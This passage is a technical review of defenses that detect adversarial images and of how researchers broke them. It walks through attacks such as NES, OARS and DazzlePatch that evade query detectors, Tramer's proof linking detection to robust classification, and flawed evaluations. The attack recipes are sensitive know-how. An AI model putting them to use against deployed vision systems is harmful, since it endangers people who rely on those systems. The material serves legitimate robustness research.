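The comparison with cryptography fails because autoencoders trained on the same task with similar images behave alike, whereas knowing one key of a good cipher reveals nothing about another. An image that fools 32 of these autoencoders will usually fool another.

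### Watching for near-duplicate queries

An attacker who can't build a good substitute can query the defended model and estimate the gradient from its answers. One such attack, called NES (for natural evolution strategies), sends n noisy copies of the current image and computes

∇L ≈ (1/(σn)) · Σ L(x + σuᵢ) · uᵢ,

where uᵢ is random noise and σ sets its size. The estimate gives more weight to noise that raises the loss. The attack repeats this at every step, and typically needs about 900 queries on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. Other attacks need only the predicted label, but some of them take tens of thousands of queries.

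Most of these queries are nearly identical, so a defender can store past queries and look for near-duplicates. An early detector of this kind banned an account if its queries were too similar. But attackers can open more accounts. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) found that six standard attacks each needed between 2 and 21 accounts to get past it.

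*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) proposed comparing queries across all accounts and rejecting the suspicious ones.

1. Round each of the image's 3,072 values to a multiple of 50 brightness steps, which removes most small changes.
2. Slide a window of 20 values along the image and compute a hash, a short scrambled code, for each of the 3,053 positions. A secret random value keeps attackers from predicting the hashes.
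3. Keep the 50 highest hashes as the image's fingerprint.
4. Reject the image if more than half of its fingerprint matches that of an earlier query.

Changing one value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so the fingerprint hardly changes. Blacklight detected most attacks within two to six queries. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. It must clear its memory about once a day, but its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete an attack.

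The perturbation bound leaves attackers more room to evade detection than Li and colleagues suggested. They argued that evasion was close to impossible because an attacker's queries have to stay near the original image. But their bound of 0.05 is about 13 brightness steps, and shifting every value by that much changes about a quarter of the rounded values. If these changes were independent, only 0.3% of the windows would stay the same. Neighboring pixels are similar, so the true share of unchanged windows is higher, but two images within the bound can still have very different fingerprints. The bound also applies only to the final image, so the queries used to find it can contain much more noise.

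### Learning from rejections

Feng and colleagues developed an adaptive attack called OARS (oracle-guided adaptive rejection sampling), which uses the detector's rejections to learn how different its queries must be from one another to avoid detection. When applied to the NES attack, OARS first tunes the size of the noise.

1. Send 20 noisy copies of the image, with σ in the middle of a chosen range.
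2. If the detector rejects too many, raise σ. Otherwise, lower it. Repeat this as a binary search to find the smallest σ that usually passes.
3. Estimate the gradient using that σ, replacing each rejected query with a new random one.

OARS tunes the attack's step size in the same way. The attacker doesn't have to reverse the hashes or even know which detector is running.

Feng and colleagues added OARS to six attacks that had never succeeded against Blacklight. Success rates rose to 81–99% on CIFAR-10 and 38–100% on ImageNet. NES needed about 1,500 queries on CIFAR-10 instead of 900, which adds less than a dollar at typical commercial prices. The largest extra cost for any attack was about $18.

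One stricter threshold raised Blacklight's false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but all six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Combining Blacklight with a second query detector left attack success rates at 63% to 95%. A defender could return random labels instead of rejections to make it harder for an attacker to learn from the responses, but then someone who submitted the same clean image twice might get a wrong label.

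### Correlation over time

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) proposed a detector that first collects similar queries and then tests whether they look like an attack. The first phase resembles Blacklight, but with coarser, randomized rounding. The second phase tracks the probability of one label over a sequence of at least 15 similar queries. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so successive probabilities tend to be correlated. Frames from a security camera also look alike, but Lee and colleagues expected the probabilities for those frames to vary independently.

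They reported that the detector caught every attack on average, with a 6% false-positive rate on ImageNet. Blacklight's default settings had a false-positive rate of 42% on the same mixture of images, mostly because of camera frames.

Lee and colleagues write that OARS can succeed against their detector only by adding a lot of noise. In their tests, no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries, but they tested only the first phase, with two attacks and 20 images from each dataset. Even an attack with a true success rate of 14% would fail on all 20 images about 5% of the time.

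Lee and colleagues' version of OARS may also have been weak. It never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, while Feng and colleagues had reached success rates of 82% and 98% with the same two attacks. The two papers' results were closer on ImageNet. Lee and colleagues did not try NES, which had succeeded every time against Blacklight on ImageNet. They also did not try an attack designed to hide the correlation that the second phase checks for.

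### DazzlePatch

Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, examined three newer detectors whose designers had reported that OARS never succeeded against them. Two were vulnerable to Square, an existing attack that changes random squares of the image. With an L∞ bound of 0.05, Square succeeded 99.8% of the time against one and 67.5% against the other, after restarts and with more squares per step.

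The third detector, AdvQDet, was much stronger. It compares queries using features from a version of CLIP trained to give an image and its altered copies similar features. OARS failed because AdvQDet flagged every query after the first three, so the attacker had no more accepted queries to learn from.

Ali and colleagues designed the DazzlePatch attack to make its queries look different from one another. It cuts out the center of the image, a little over half of the area, and pastes it into a new photograph for every query. The attack modifies only the center and averages its results over several backgrounds. Once the classifier gives a wrong label, the attack keeps raising the classifier's confidence in that label, so that the label is more likely to remain when the last step restores the original border. Restoring the border keeps the final image within the bound, which the queries exceeded.

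With a bound of 0.05, which AdvQDet's designers had used in their own tests, DazzlePatch fooled AdvQDet on 21% of 200 ImageNet images in one run and 39% within ten runs. After 22 runs, with the bound raised in stages to 0.09, it had succeeded on 75.5%. Randomly cropping each query reduced this final rate to 49%, partly because cropping removes some of the misleading border.

AdvQDet also wrongly flags clean images that are similar to each other. With one threshold, it flagged all 60 traffic signs showing a speed limit of 20 as near-duplicates of other kinds of sign. With a stricter similarity requirement, it still flagged a third of them. When AdvQDet flags an image, it returns the label of the most similar earlier query, so a driver-assistance system could receive the wrong speed limit even without an attack.

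### Attacks prepared offline

A query detector can detect an attack only if the attacker develops it by querying the defended model. In their attack on MagNet, Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 optimization steps per image on their own autoencoders, so the defender would have received only the finished image, with no near-duplicates to compare it with. An attacker can also train a substitute model on public photographs, which requires no queries.

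Designers of query detectors generally leave transfer attacks to other defenses. Li and colleagues argue that transfer is much less reliable for targeted attacks and larger models, and suggest combining Blacklight with a classifier trained on adversarial examples from other networks. Blacklight would then make it harder to refine an image through queries, but only the classifier would protect against an image prepared offline. Ali and colleagues write that nobody has systematically tested query detectors against transfer attacks.

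## Why detecting is nearly as hard as classifying correctly

The attacks described so far each broke a particular detector, so they left open whether another detector could resist attack. Tramèr proved that any detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier that labels images correctly under changes of size ε/2. The classifier would be far too slow to use, but it would need no extra training data.

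Tramèr compares two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10. The first is that a classifier has a robust accuracy of 90% at an L∞ bound of 4/255. The second is that a detector has a robust accuracy with detection of 90% at 8/255. According to the theorem, the two claims are equivalent except for computing time. Specialists would doubt the first, because the best classifier trained without outside data reached only about 79% at that bound when Tramèr wrote. The second sounds more believable because detection seems easier.

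### Two kinds of risk

Let f be a classifier that must always give a label, and let g be a classifier with a detector attached, which can either give a label or reject. Take a random image x with the correct label y. The robust risk of f is the probability that some permitted change fools it:

Risk(f, ε) = Pr[ f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within ε of x ].

For g, the robust risk with detection is

Risk_det(g, ε) = Pr[ g(x) ≠ y, or g accepts some x′ within ε of x and gives it a wrong label ].

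Here g(x) ≠ y includes rejecting the clean image. Subtracting this risk from 100% gives the robust accuracy with detection.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Suppose g has a robust risk with detection of β at distance ε. Tramèr uses g to build f, which labels an image x′ as follows.

1. Run g on x′. If g accepts the image, return g's label.
2. If g rejects it, search for any image within ε/2 of x′ that g accepts, and return the label g gives that image.
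3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

The theorem states that f has robust risk at most β at ε/2 and makes no more mistakes on clean images than g does.

Suppose images are points on a line, with a clean photograph of a cat at 0, and let ε be 8. The classifier g labels everything from −3 to 3 "cat", rejects everything between 3 and 9, and labels everything from 9 upward "dog". If an attacker moves the cat to 4, g rejects it. The classifier f then searches from 0 to 8, where g accepts only cats, and returns "cat". If the attacker moves the image to 6, which is more than ε/2, f searches from 2 to 10. It could find a cat at 2 or a dog at 10, so its answer is no longer reliable.

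To prove the theorem, suppose f gives a wrong label to some x′ within ε/2 of a clean image x. This can happen in three ways, and in each case g also fails on x.

1. **g accepted x′ and mislabeled it.** Since x′ is within ε/2 of x, it is also within ε, so g is not robust on x.
2. **g rejected x′, and f copied a wrong label from an accepted image x″.** The triangle inequality says that going from x to x″ directly is never longer than going through x′. The distance from x to x″ is therefore at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so g accepts and mislabels an image within ε of x.
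3. **g rejected every image within ε/2 of x′, and f guessed.** The clean image x is one of those images, so g rejects a clean image, which counts as a failure.

So f fails only on images where g also fails. Clean accuracy can't fall either, because f copies g's label whenever g accepts.

The argument comes from the theory of error-correcting codes. A simple code sends each bit three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If one or two bits flip, the receiver detects the error because the result is not a valid message. If only one bit flips, the receiver can also correct the error by choosing the nearest valid message, so 010 becomes 000. But if two bits flip, 000 might arrive as 011, and the receiver would wrongly choose 111. In general, a code that detects n errors can correct about n/2. In the theorem, the clean image corresponds to the valid message and the attack to the bit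 flips.

Some known limits on classifiers carry over to detectors. Earlier work proved that on certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy has a robust risk of at least β at some distance ε. A detector with the same clean accuracy must then have a risk of at least β at 2ε, because otherwise the classifier f built from it would have a risk below β at ε, contradicting the earlier proof. (The paper gives the detector's distance as ε/2, but the argument only supports 2ε.) Proofs that robust classification needs more training data also carry over, but proofs that learning a robust classifier takes too much computation do not, because f is itself slow.

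### Turning a classifier into a detector

The reverse construction starts with a classifier f that is robust at ε/2 and builds a system g that is robust with detection at ε. Given an image x′, g searches within distance ε/2 for an image that f labels differently from x′. If there is one, g rejects x′. Otherwise, it returns f's label for x′.

Suppose g accepts an x′ within ε of x and gives it a wrong label. Then f gives that same wrong label to every image within ε/2 of x′, including the one halfway between x and x′. That image is also within ε/2 of x, so f was not robust on x. Tramèr states this result for any distance, but the proof requires a halfway image. Under L2 and L∞, the average of the two images is always halfway between them. A halfway image may not exist if the distance is the number of changed pixels. If ε is 1, for example, no other image is within ε/2 of x′, so g never rejects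 anything.

This construction reduces clean accuracy. Because g rejects a clean image if f labels anything within ε/2 of it differently, the clean accuracy of g equals the robust accuracy of f at ε/2. For example, a 2021 classifier by Rebuffi and colleagues is about 79% accurate on CIFAR-10 under attack at 4/255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, lists its accuracy as about 64% at 8/255 and 88.5% on clean images. An ideal detector built from it would be about 79% accurate in both cases. The factor of two in ε is therefore a real advantage for detection, but a much smaller one than many papers assumed.

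### When rejecting has a cost

The reverse construction may reject images that have barely changed. Chen and colleagues, whose measure counts a rejection as an error if the change is at most a fraction α of ε, worked out how much rejection helps under that rule. Their system takes a classifier f and rejects every image within δε of its decision boundary, where δ is between 0 and 1. For tasks with two classes, they proved that its error is at most the robust risk of f at distance

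ε′ = max{ (α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε }.

The best choice of δ makes the two terms equal, which gives ε′ = (1 + α)ε/2. If rejecting an altered image never counts as an error, α is 0 and ε′ is ε/2, as in Tramèr's result. If rejecting any change up to half of ε counts as an error, α is 0.5 and ε′ rises to 0.75ε. At α = 1, ε′ equals ε and the option to reject has no guaranteed benefit. Chen and colleagues also showed that on some simple tasks no system can do better than this bound.

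They then built a practical version, which replaces the exhaustive search with ten PGD steps. If PGD changes the label within a small radius, the system rejects the image. Yu and colleagues' step test did the opposite, rejecting images that were too hard to attack. The PGD version depends on an adversarially trained classifier, because clean images often lie very close to a decision boundary in an ordinary one.

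On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues set the radius to about 1.4/255, so that the system rejected about 5% of the clean images it would otherwise have labeled correctly. For ε = 8/255, the theoretical construction would use a radius of 4/255. Against attacks designed for the system, its robust accuracy with detection was 57.1% at 8/255, compared with 50.0% for the same kind of classifier when it rejected images with low confidence. At 16/255, the figures were 21.9% and 15.1%. When every rejection counted as an error, the system's accuracy at 8/255 was at most 45.9%.

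The gain of about seven points is modest, but more credible than most detector results because the attacks were strong. A standard set of attacks left the system with 61.5%, and Chen and colleagues' best single attack lowered this to 57.2%. The system's main drawback is speed, since each image requires ten forward and backward passes through the network and two ordinary predictions.

### An audit of fourteen detectors

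Tramèr used the theorem to check the published claims for 14 detectors. For each one, he estimated the robust accuracy with detection at ε and compared it with the robust accuracy, at ε/2, of the best classifier he knew of. If the detector's figure was much higher, its designers had implicitly claimed a breakthrough in robust classification. He likens this check to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's rule of thumb that a claimed mathematical breakthrough is suspect when its method seems to prove something much stronger that the paper never discusses.

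Few papers reported robust accuracy with detection, so Tramèr often had to estimate it by adding up the possible errors. A detector that Raghuram and colleagues proposed in 2021 is an example. Its classifier mislabeled 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images. At a false-positive rate of 20%, the detector missed 19% of adaptive attacks within an L2 distance of 4. This gives

100% − (5% + 19% + 20%) = 56%.

The sum may count some images twice, such as a clean image that the classifier mislabels and the detector also rejects, so 56% is a minimum. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier exists with robust accuracy of at least 56% at an L2 distance of 2. The best classifier in the audit reached 10% at that distance.

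The table gives the audit's results for CIFAR-10. It includes three detectors from work not yet described: an anomaly detector by Miller and colleagues, a check on the network's inner layers by Ma and Liu, and the detector by Raghuram and colleagues. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma designed the generative classifier that Tramèr and colleagues later evaded by matching features.

| Detector | Bound ε | Claimed accuracy at ε, with rejection | Best classifier at ε/2 |
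|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | L2, 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | L2, 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | L2, 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | L2, 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | L∞, 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Roth and colleagues | L∞, 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | L∞, 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
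| Li, Bradshaw and Sharma | L∞, 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |

Miller and colleagues' claim implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at an L2 distance of 1.45, two and a half times the best figure then known. Across all three datasets, the claims for 12 of the 14 detectors imply a classifier better than any then available.

The most extreme claim was that Raghuram and colleagues' detector kept at least 74% accuracy on MNIST at an L2 distance of 8.9. This is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace the image with a real example of another digit and stay within the bound, and there would be no reason to reject that image.

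Some of the 12 claims were more plausible. Yu and colleagues' claim for ImageNet implied 7% robust accuracy at half its bound, compared with 5% for the classifier. Tramèr also had to treat each paper's attacks as the strongest possible. Many papers had tested only fixed attacks, so some designers may have been claiming only to detect those.

Passing the audit is not evidence that a detector works, because the audit can only flag claims that are implausibly high. Roth and colleagues' noise test was one of the two that passed, since its 66% is below the classifier's 79%, but logit matching later reduced its detection rate to zero.

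### How the claims compare with today's classifiers

Robust classifiers have improved since the audit, so the comparison could have changed. As of April 2026, the best CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench had a robust accuracy of 73.71% at an L∞ bound of 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists another with 75.28% under the leaderboard's standard attacks, but an attack adapted to that model lowered its accuracy to 73.10%.

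Most of the large gaps remain. Lee and colleagues' claim implies a robust accuracy of 81% at 10/255, and Li, Bradshaw and Sharma's implies 80% at 13/255. No classifier on the leaderboard can exceed 73.71% at either bound, because robust accuracy cannot rise as the bound grows. Ma and Liu's claim implies 96% at 2/255, but no classifier on the leaderboard reaches 96% even on clean images. Yin and colleagues' claim implies 90% at an L2 distance of 0.85, whereas the best figure in Bunzel's data is 87.28% at the smaller distance of 0.5.

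The comparison is less direct for Miller and colleagues' claim, because the leaderboard tests L2 attacks only at a distance of 0.5. In *SDM* (2026), a standard attack at an L2 distance of 1.5 succeeded 93% of the time against one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. Better classifiers were available, but the best one would have to have improved from 30% to 75% since the audit to match the claim. Over the same period, the best result at an L∞ bound of 8/255 for classifiers trained without outside photographs rose only nine points, from 64.58% to 73.71%.

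Raghuram and colleagues' claim is also still far above the baseline, although the audit's figure of 10% was too low. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) had already reported a certified accuracy of 19% at an L2 distance of 2, so the best classifier's robust accuracy at that distance was at least 19%. It also reported a certified accuracy of 30% at a distance of 1.5, which is close to the audit's baseline for Miller and colleagues.

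The narrower gaps may have closed. Feinman and colleagues' claim was only seven points above the best classifier, and an improvement like the one on the leaderboard would exceed it. But Hendrycks and Gimpel's claim implies 76% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 5/255, and the ten most robust ImageNet classifiers in Bunzel's study average only 77.9% on clean images. A classifier with that average accuracy could lose only about two points under attack and still match the claim.

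### Certified detectors match the prediction

Weak attacks can't inflate certified results, so those results are a cleaner test of whether detectors can withstand about twice the ε that classifiers can. Tramèr compared a certified CIFAR-10 detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues with a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues.

| Detector's bound ε | Certified detector at ε | Certified classifier at ε/2 |
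|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The figures are within two percentage points of each other. By the reverse construction, the classifier's 39% at 4/255 implies a slow detector with 39% at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector comes close to that 39% and is fast enough to use.

The theorem does not require such a close match. Given unlimited time, anyone could certify an ordinary robust classifier by checking every image within the bound, so a slow certified classifier could be much better than any existing one. Two comparisons are also a small sample, and both systems are weak in absolute terms. RobustBench lists Zhang and colleagues' network for 8/255 at only 44.73% accuracy on clean images.

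### What a slow classifier would show

The theorem implies that a very robust detector would solve most of the problem of robust classification, which researchers have worked on for years with limited success. It does not rule out good detectors. People easily recognize slightly altered photographs, so robust classifiers and detectors can presumably exist.

The main objection is that f is too slow to count as a solution. When ε/2 is 4/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine brightness levels, which gives as many as 10²⁹³¹ images to check. If g is robust, it labels every accepted image in that range correctly, so a faster search would be enough if it found one of them. But g is usually a neural network, and a fast search could miss them all.

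A detector that implied a slow robust classifier would not be surprising if unlimited computation made robust classification easy. Tramèr argues that data is the more likely limit. Schmidt and colleagues had proved that in one artificial task, robust classification needs more training data than standard classification, however much computation is available. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can also reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is extending that robustness to new images. f also uses its unlimited computation only after training, when it searches for an image whose label it can copy, so it is probably weaker than a classifier that could also use unlimited computation to learn. This evidence is suggestive, and Tramèr acknowledges that he doesn't know whether unlimited computation would make robust classification easy.

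Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, later modeled an attacker and a defender who both have limited computing power. They proved that detecting bad inputs and answering them correctly are equivalent for classification. The equivalence fails for generative tasks, where one input can have many acceptable outputs. Under certain cryptographic assumptions, they constructed a generative task on which a defender can answer correctly but can't detect the attack. Designers of detectors had hoped that detection would be the easier problem.

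In October 2026, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss published a rewritten version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* It proves that for some generative tasks, a defender who computes more after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. This is relevant to Tramèr's argument because f also does its extra work after the input arrives. But the tasks in the proof use encryption to hide their answers, so the result is little evidence about whether extra computation would help with photographs.

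For classification, Gluch and colleagues proved that every learnable task has either an attack that fools all much weaker defenders or a defense that withstands all much weaker attackers. "Much weaker" means having less than roughly the square root of the other side's resources, so if one side can use a million units of computation, the guarantee covers opponents with fewer than about a thousand. The attackers in this proof can send any input, not just a slightly altered photograph, so the result doesn't show whether a detector can work within a bound of 8/255.

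Tramèr's proof also depends on measuring changes with a true metric, which must obey the triangle inequality. Adversarial patches replace one connected area of an image with a pattern that fools the classifier. Researchers usually measure a patch by the area it covers, which violates this inequality. Suppose an attacker puts a 5-by-5 patch in the top left corner of an image and then another in the bottom right corner. Each patch covers 25 pixels, but a single square patch that made both changes would have to cover the whole image. The second case of the proof adds two such steps together, so it fails for patches. Tramèr left open whether a similar theorem holds for them.

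## How weak tests made detectors look strong

Tramèr's audit found that the claims for 12 of 14 detectors implied a better classifier than any then available. Most of those claims were probably overstated because the tests were too weak. Robustness is harder to measure than accuracy on clean images, because it depends on every change within ε and a test can try only some of them. When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within ε or the attack missed one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, argue that careless evaluation has often slowed progress even on small image perturbations, which they call a "toy" problem.

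### Three re-evaluations

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner re-evaluated ten defenses from the first seven papers on detection. Three use a second neural network, three use principal components, two are statistical tests, one randomizes the network, and one blurs the image. The blur and a classifier that uses only an image's first principal components don't reject any images.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their designers had believed, even when the attacker ignored the defense. Against a white-box attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. For all ten, people could not tell the altered CIFAR-10 images from the originals.

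In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses from three leading machine-learning conferences. They picked one defense per idea and reported every one they had picked, whatever the result. Five have a detection step:

- Roth and colleagues' test with random noise;
- the generative classifier that rejects images with unusual class probabilities;
- the speech detector that compares two transcripts;
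- Yin and colleagues' detectors for each class;
- Yu and colleagues' test for images that are both stable and easy to attack.

All thirteen defenses were less robust than their designers had claimed, and most were no better than a baseline model. The designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

In 2021, Bryniarski and colleagues attacked four detectors that they described as previously unbroken: the honeypot defense, Dense Layer Analysis, the Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector and the steganalysis detector. They tested each on the dataset where it worked best. With ε at 0.01, the designers' own results implied that attacks would succeed at most 2% to 13% of the time, depending on the detector. The new attacks succeeded 83% to 100% of the time. They took a few minutes for CIFAR-10 and a few hours for ImageNet on a single graphics processor.

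The three studies cover 27 different defenses. Only five of the defenses from 2020 can reject an input, and leaving out the rest of that group brings the total to 19. The defenses aren't a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate the share of all detectors that would fail. The 2017 group comes closest to allowing such an estimate, since it included nearly everything published on detection at the time.

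### Adaptive tests became common but stayed weak

Almost none of the defenses in the 2017 study came with an adaptive test. According to Tramèr and colleagues, about a third of defenses had one in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. The 2018 figure comes from Athalye and colleagues' study of nine defenses from one conference. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that seven of the nine relied on gradients that were hard to follow, and that all seven failed.

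By 2020, designers were following the advice to test adaptively, but their defenses still failed. Many had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that papers on attacks were part of the cause, because they usually presented only the final, successful attack and not how it was found. The attacks that broke these defenses required no new techniques, so the designers could have built them too.

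Tests of detectors were especially prone to misleading loss functions. Tramèr and colleagues had to change the attack's objective for all five defenses with a detection step, but for only one of the other eight. In four of the five, and only one of the other eight, the loss could improve without bringing the attack closer to success. This makes sense because an attack on a detector has to both fool the classifier and evade the detector, which leaves more ways to write a misleading loss.

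### What went wrong in the tests

Many early detectors got good results because they were tested against weak attacks. Several designers relied on the one-step gradient attack, which was not meant to find the best adversarial examples. In Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST, the dropout detector caught 96% of images from the one-step attack and JSMA, with fewer than 1% false positives, but only 75% of images from the C&W attack.

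Testing only on MNIST was another weakness. Carlini and Wagner found that, on CIFAR-10, defenses tested only on MNIST usually either could not produce an accurate classifier, missed even one-step attacks, or gave less protection than the other defenses in the study.

Even a test that targets the detector can miss images that would evade it. The first joint attack on dropout failed because its loss was hard to optimize. The attack on Yin and colleagues' class detectors could raise its loss without evading the system. Other attacks stop too soon or contain programming errors.

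Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found two faults in how Sarkar and colleagues had tested their classifier. The attack used too few PGD steps, and the network's behavior changed while the attack was running. It changed because the network used batch normalization, which rescales the values in a layer using their averages, and the code had not frozen those averages. Freezing them and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 lowered robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

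A different error affected EMPIR, one of the thirteen defenses from 2020. Its designers tested it with an attack that pushed each image away from the label the classifier predicted, rather than away from the correct label. If the classifier had already mislabeled an image, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake, which made the defense look better.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues compare a defense to a theorem and its evaluation to a proof. A critic can reject a proof by pointing to one faulty line, but critics of a defense usually have to produce working adversarial examples. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that a flaw in the evaluation should be enough to reject a claim of robustness, because we should assume a defense is not robust until there is good evidence that it is.

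Their check makes such flaws easier to find. For each clean image, it changes the classifier so that an adversarial example definitely exists, then runs the designers' attack to see whether it finds one.

1. Make a set of inner images by adding small random changes to the clean image, well within ε. Make a set of boundary images with random changes of exactly ε.
2. Run both sets through the classifier and record the features just before its last layer.
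3. Replace the last layer with a new one, trained to label the inner images 0 and the boundary images 1. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip this clean image.
4. Run the designers' attack on the modified classifier, starting from the clean image. The attack succeeds if it finds any image within ε that gets the label 1.

Each boundary image is an adversarial example by construction, so a good attack should succeed almost every time. Zimmermann and colleagues set the passing score at 95%. The test keeps the layers that make the original defense hard to attack, so an attack that fails the test is unlikely to be reliable against that defense.

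Testers also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the check is too easy to be informative. Testers can make it harder by moving the new decision boundary closer to the boundary images, which leaves less room for adversarial examples. For one defense, this lowered the scores of two weak attacks, while a stronger attack still succeeded every time.

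Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting the check at its hardest setting and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds. The tester then has some freedom to choose a setting that the attack passes, so a passing score means little unless it is compared with the score for random search.

### The inverted check for detectors

When the check is applied to a detector, the detector must also accept the planted example. The check therefore discards any boundary image that the detector flags and draws another, without changing the detector.

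An attack that ignores the detector could still pass this check by luck, because the detector may rarely flag images with random changes. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted check, in which the boundary images are ones that the detector flags. The attack has to find an image that gets the label 1 and that the detector flags. An attack that ignores the detector can't steer the detector's decision in either direction, so it should fail at least one of the two checks.

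Zimmermann and colleagues applied the method to thirteen published defenses, three of them detectors. The original evaluations of eleven defenses failed the check. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and the failed checks led Zimmermann and colleagues to break the other two. One of those two was Sarkar and colleagues' classifier, where the original attack had scored only 4%.

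The other detector reads the classifier's inner activations. Its designers had tested it with an attack that ignored the detector. That attack scored 26% on the regular check and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced it with an attack that also matched the features of a clean image. The new attack scored 99% and lowered the system's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the check. EMPIR's passed because the modified classifier labels every clean image correctly, so it doesn't matter whether the attack uses the predicted label or the correct one. For the other defense, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the check harder.

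An attack can also fail the check and still break a defense, as four of the improved attacks did. One was Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on the honeypot defense, so a stronger attack on that defense may exist. The check assumes that the classifier's last layer computes weighted sums of the features. Nearest-neighbor classifiers need a modified version of the check, and it may be impossible to build one for generative classifiers.

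A simpler check is to remove the perturbation bound. The attacker can then replace the image with anything, including a real photograph from another class, so robust accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of attacks on image classifiers for voting, ran this check with ε set to 255/255. One multi-step attack still left a network with 16% accuracy because the cross-entropy loss gave the attack too little gradient to follow.

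### When the attack breaks the rules

An attack can also make a defense look weaker than it is. In 2024, a team that included Carlini and Tramèr reported reducing the accuracy of a defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere to nearly zero. The defense has no detector and instead combines predictions from several layers of a network at several image resolutions.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, traced part of that result to a programming error. The attack ran PGD for up to 20 rounds and limited the change in each round to 8/255. But it measured that change from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the changes added up. The total was about 30.5/255 after four rounds and could reach 160/255 after 20, twenty times the intended bound.

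Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) acknowledged the mistake and corrected their report, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. In the new version, they kept the changes within 8/255, and accuracy still fell from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. The defense was much weaker than its designers had reported, but it still gave some protection. Fort, one of the designers, measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 with a larger version, a figure he called preliminary.

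Fort also questioned whether every successful attack within 8/255 should count as a failure. He showed a lecture audience two altered images, one of a house and one of the sea. Given a short list of classes, people mostly chose "road" and "mountain", the same wrong labels the model gave. Two images and a short list are weak evidence, but a test that counts such cases as failures could understate how robust a model is.

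### Rare attacks and false alarms

A detector's accuracy on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images can also overstate how useful it would be in practice, where attacks may be much rarer. If 100 of a million inputs are attacks, a detector that catches 99% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag 99 attacks and 9,999 clean images.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
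| Attacks | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Clean inputs | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs is 99% accurate, however common attacks are. If 100 of a million inputs are attacks, fewer than 1% of its alarms are real. In a balanced test set, where half of the inputs are attacks, 99% of its alarms are real. A detector that accepts everything would be 99.99% accurate on the million inputs.

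In general, if a share p of inputs are attacks, and the true-positive and false-positive rates are T and F, the share of alarms that are real is

pT / ( pT + (1 − p)F ).

When attacks are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends much more on the false-alarm rate F than on the detection rate T. Raising T from 99% to 100% in the example adds one real alarm. For half of the alarms to be real, F would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one false alarm in 10,000 clean inputs. The CIFAR-10 test set, with 10,000 images, is too small to measure a rate that low with any precision.

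The example also assumes that the attackers ignore the detector. If they use a joint attack that evades it 90% of the time, there are only 10 real alarms alongside the 9,999 false ones. That may be tolerable if each alarm only means retaking a photograph, but the system would be unusable if each one stopped a vehicle.

### Can adaptive attacks be automated?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each one has to suit a particular defense. Algorithms such as PGD had already automated the search for the perturbation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes them as simple algorithms that need little computation and break image defenses far more effectively than any person could. But someone still had to read the defense's code, find the weak point and write a loss function. Ready-made collections of attacks did not remove that work for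 detectors, because such collections are generally hard to apply to systems that can reject an image.

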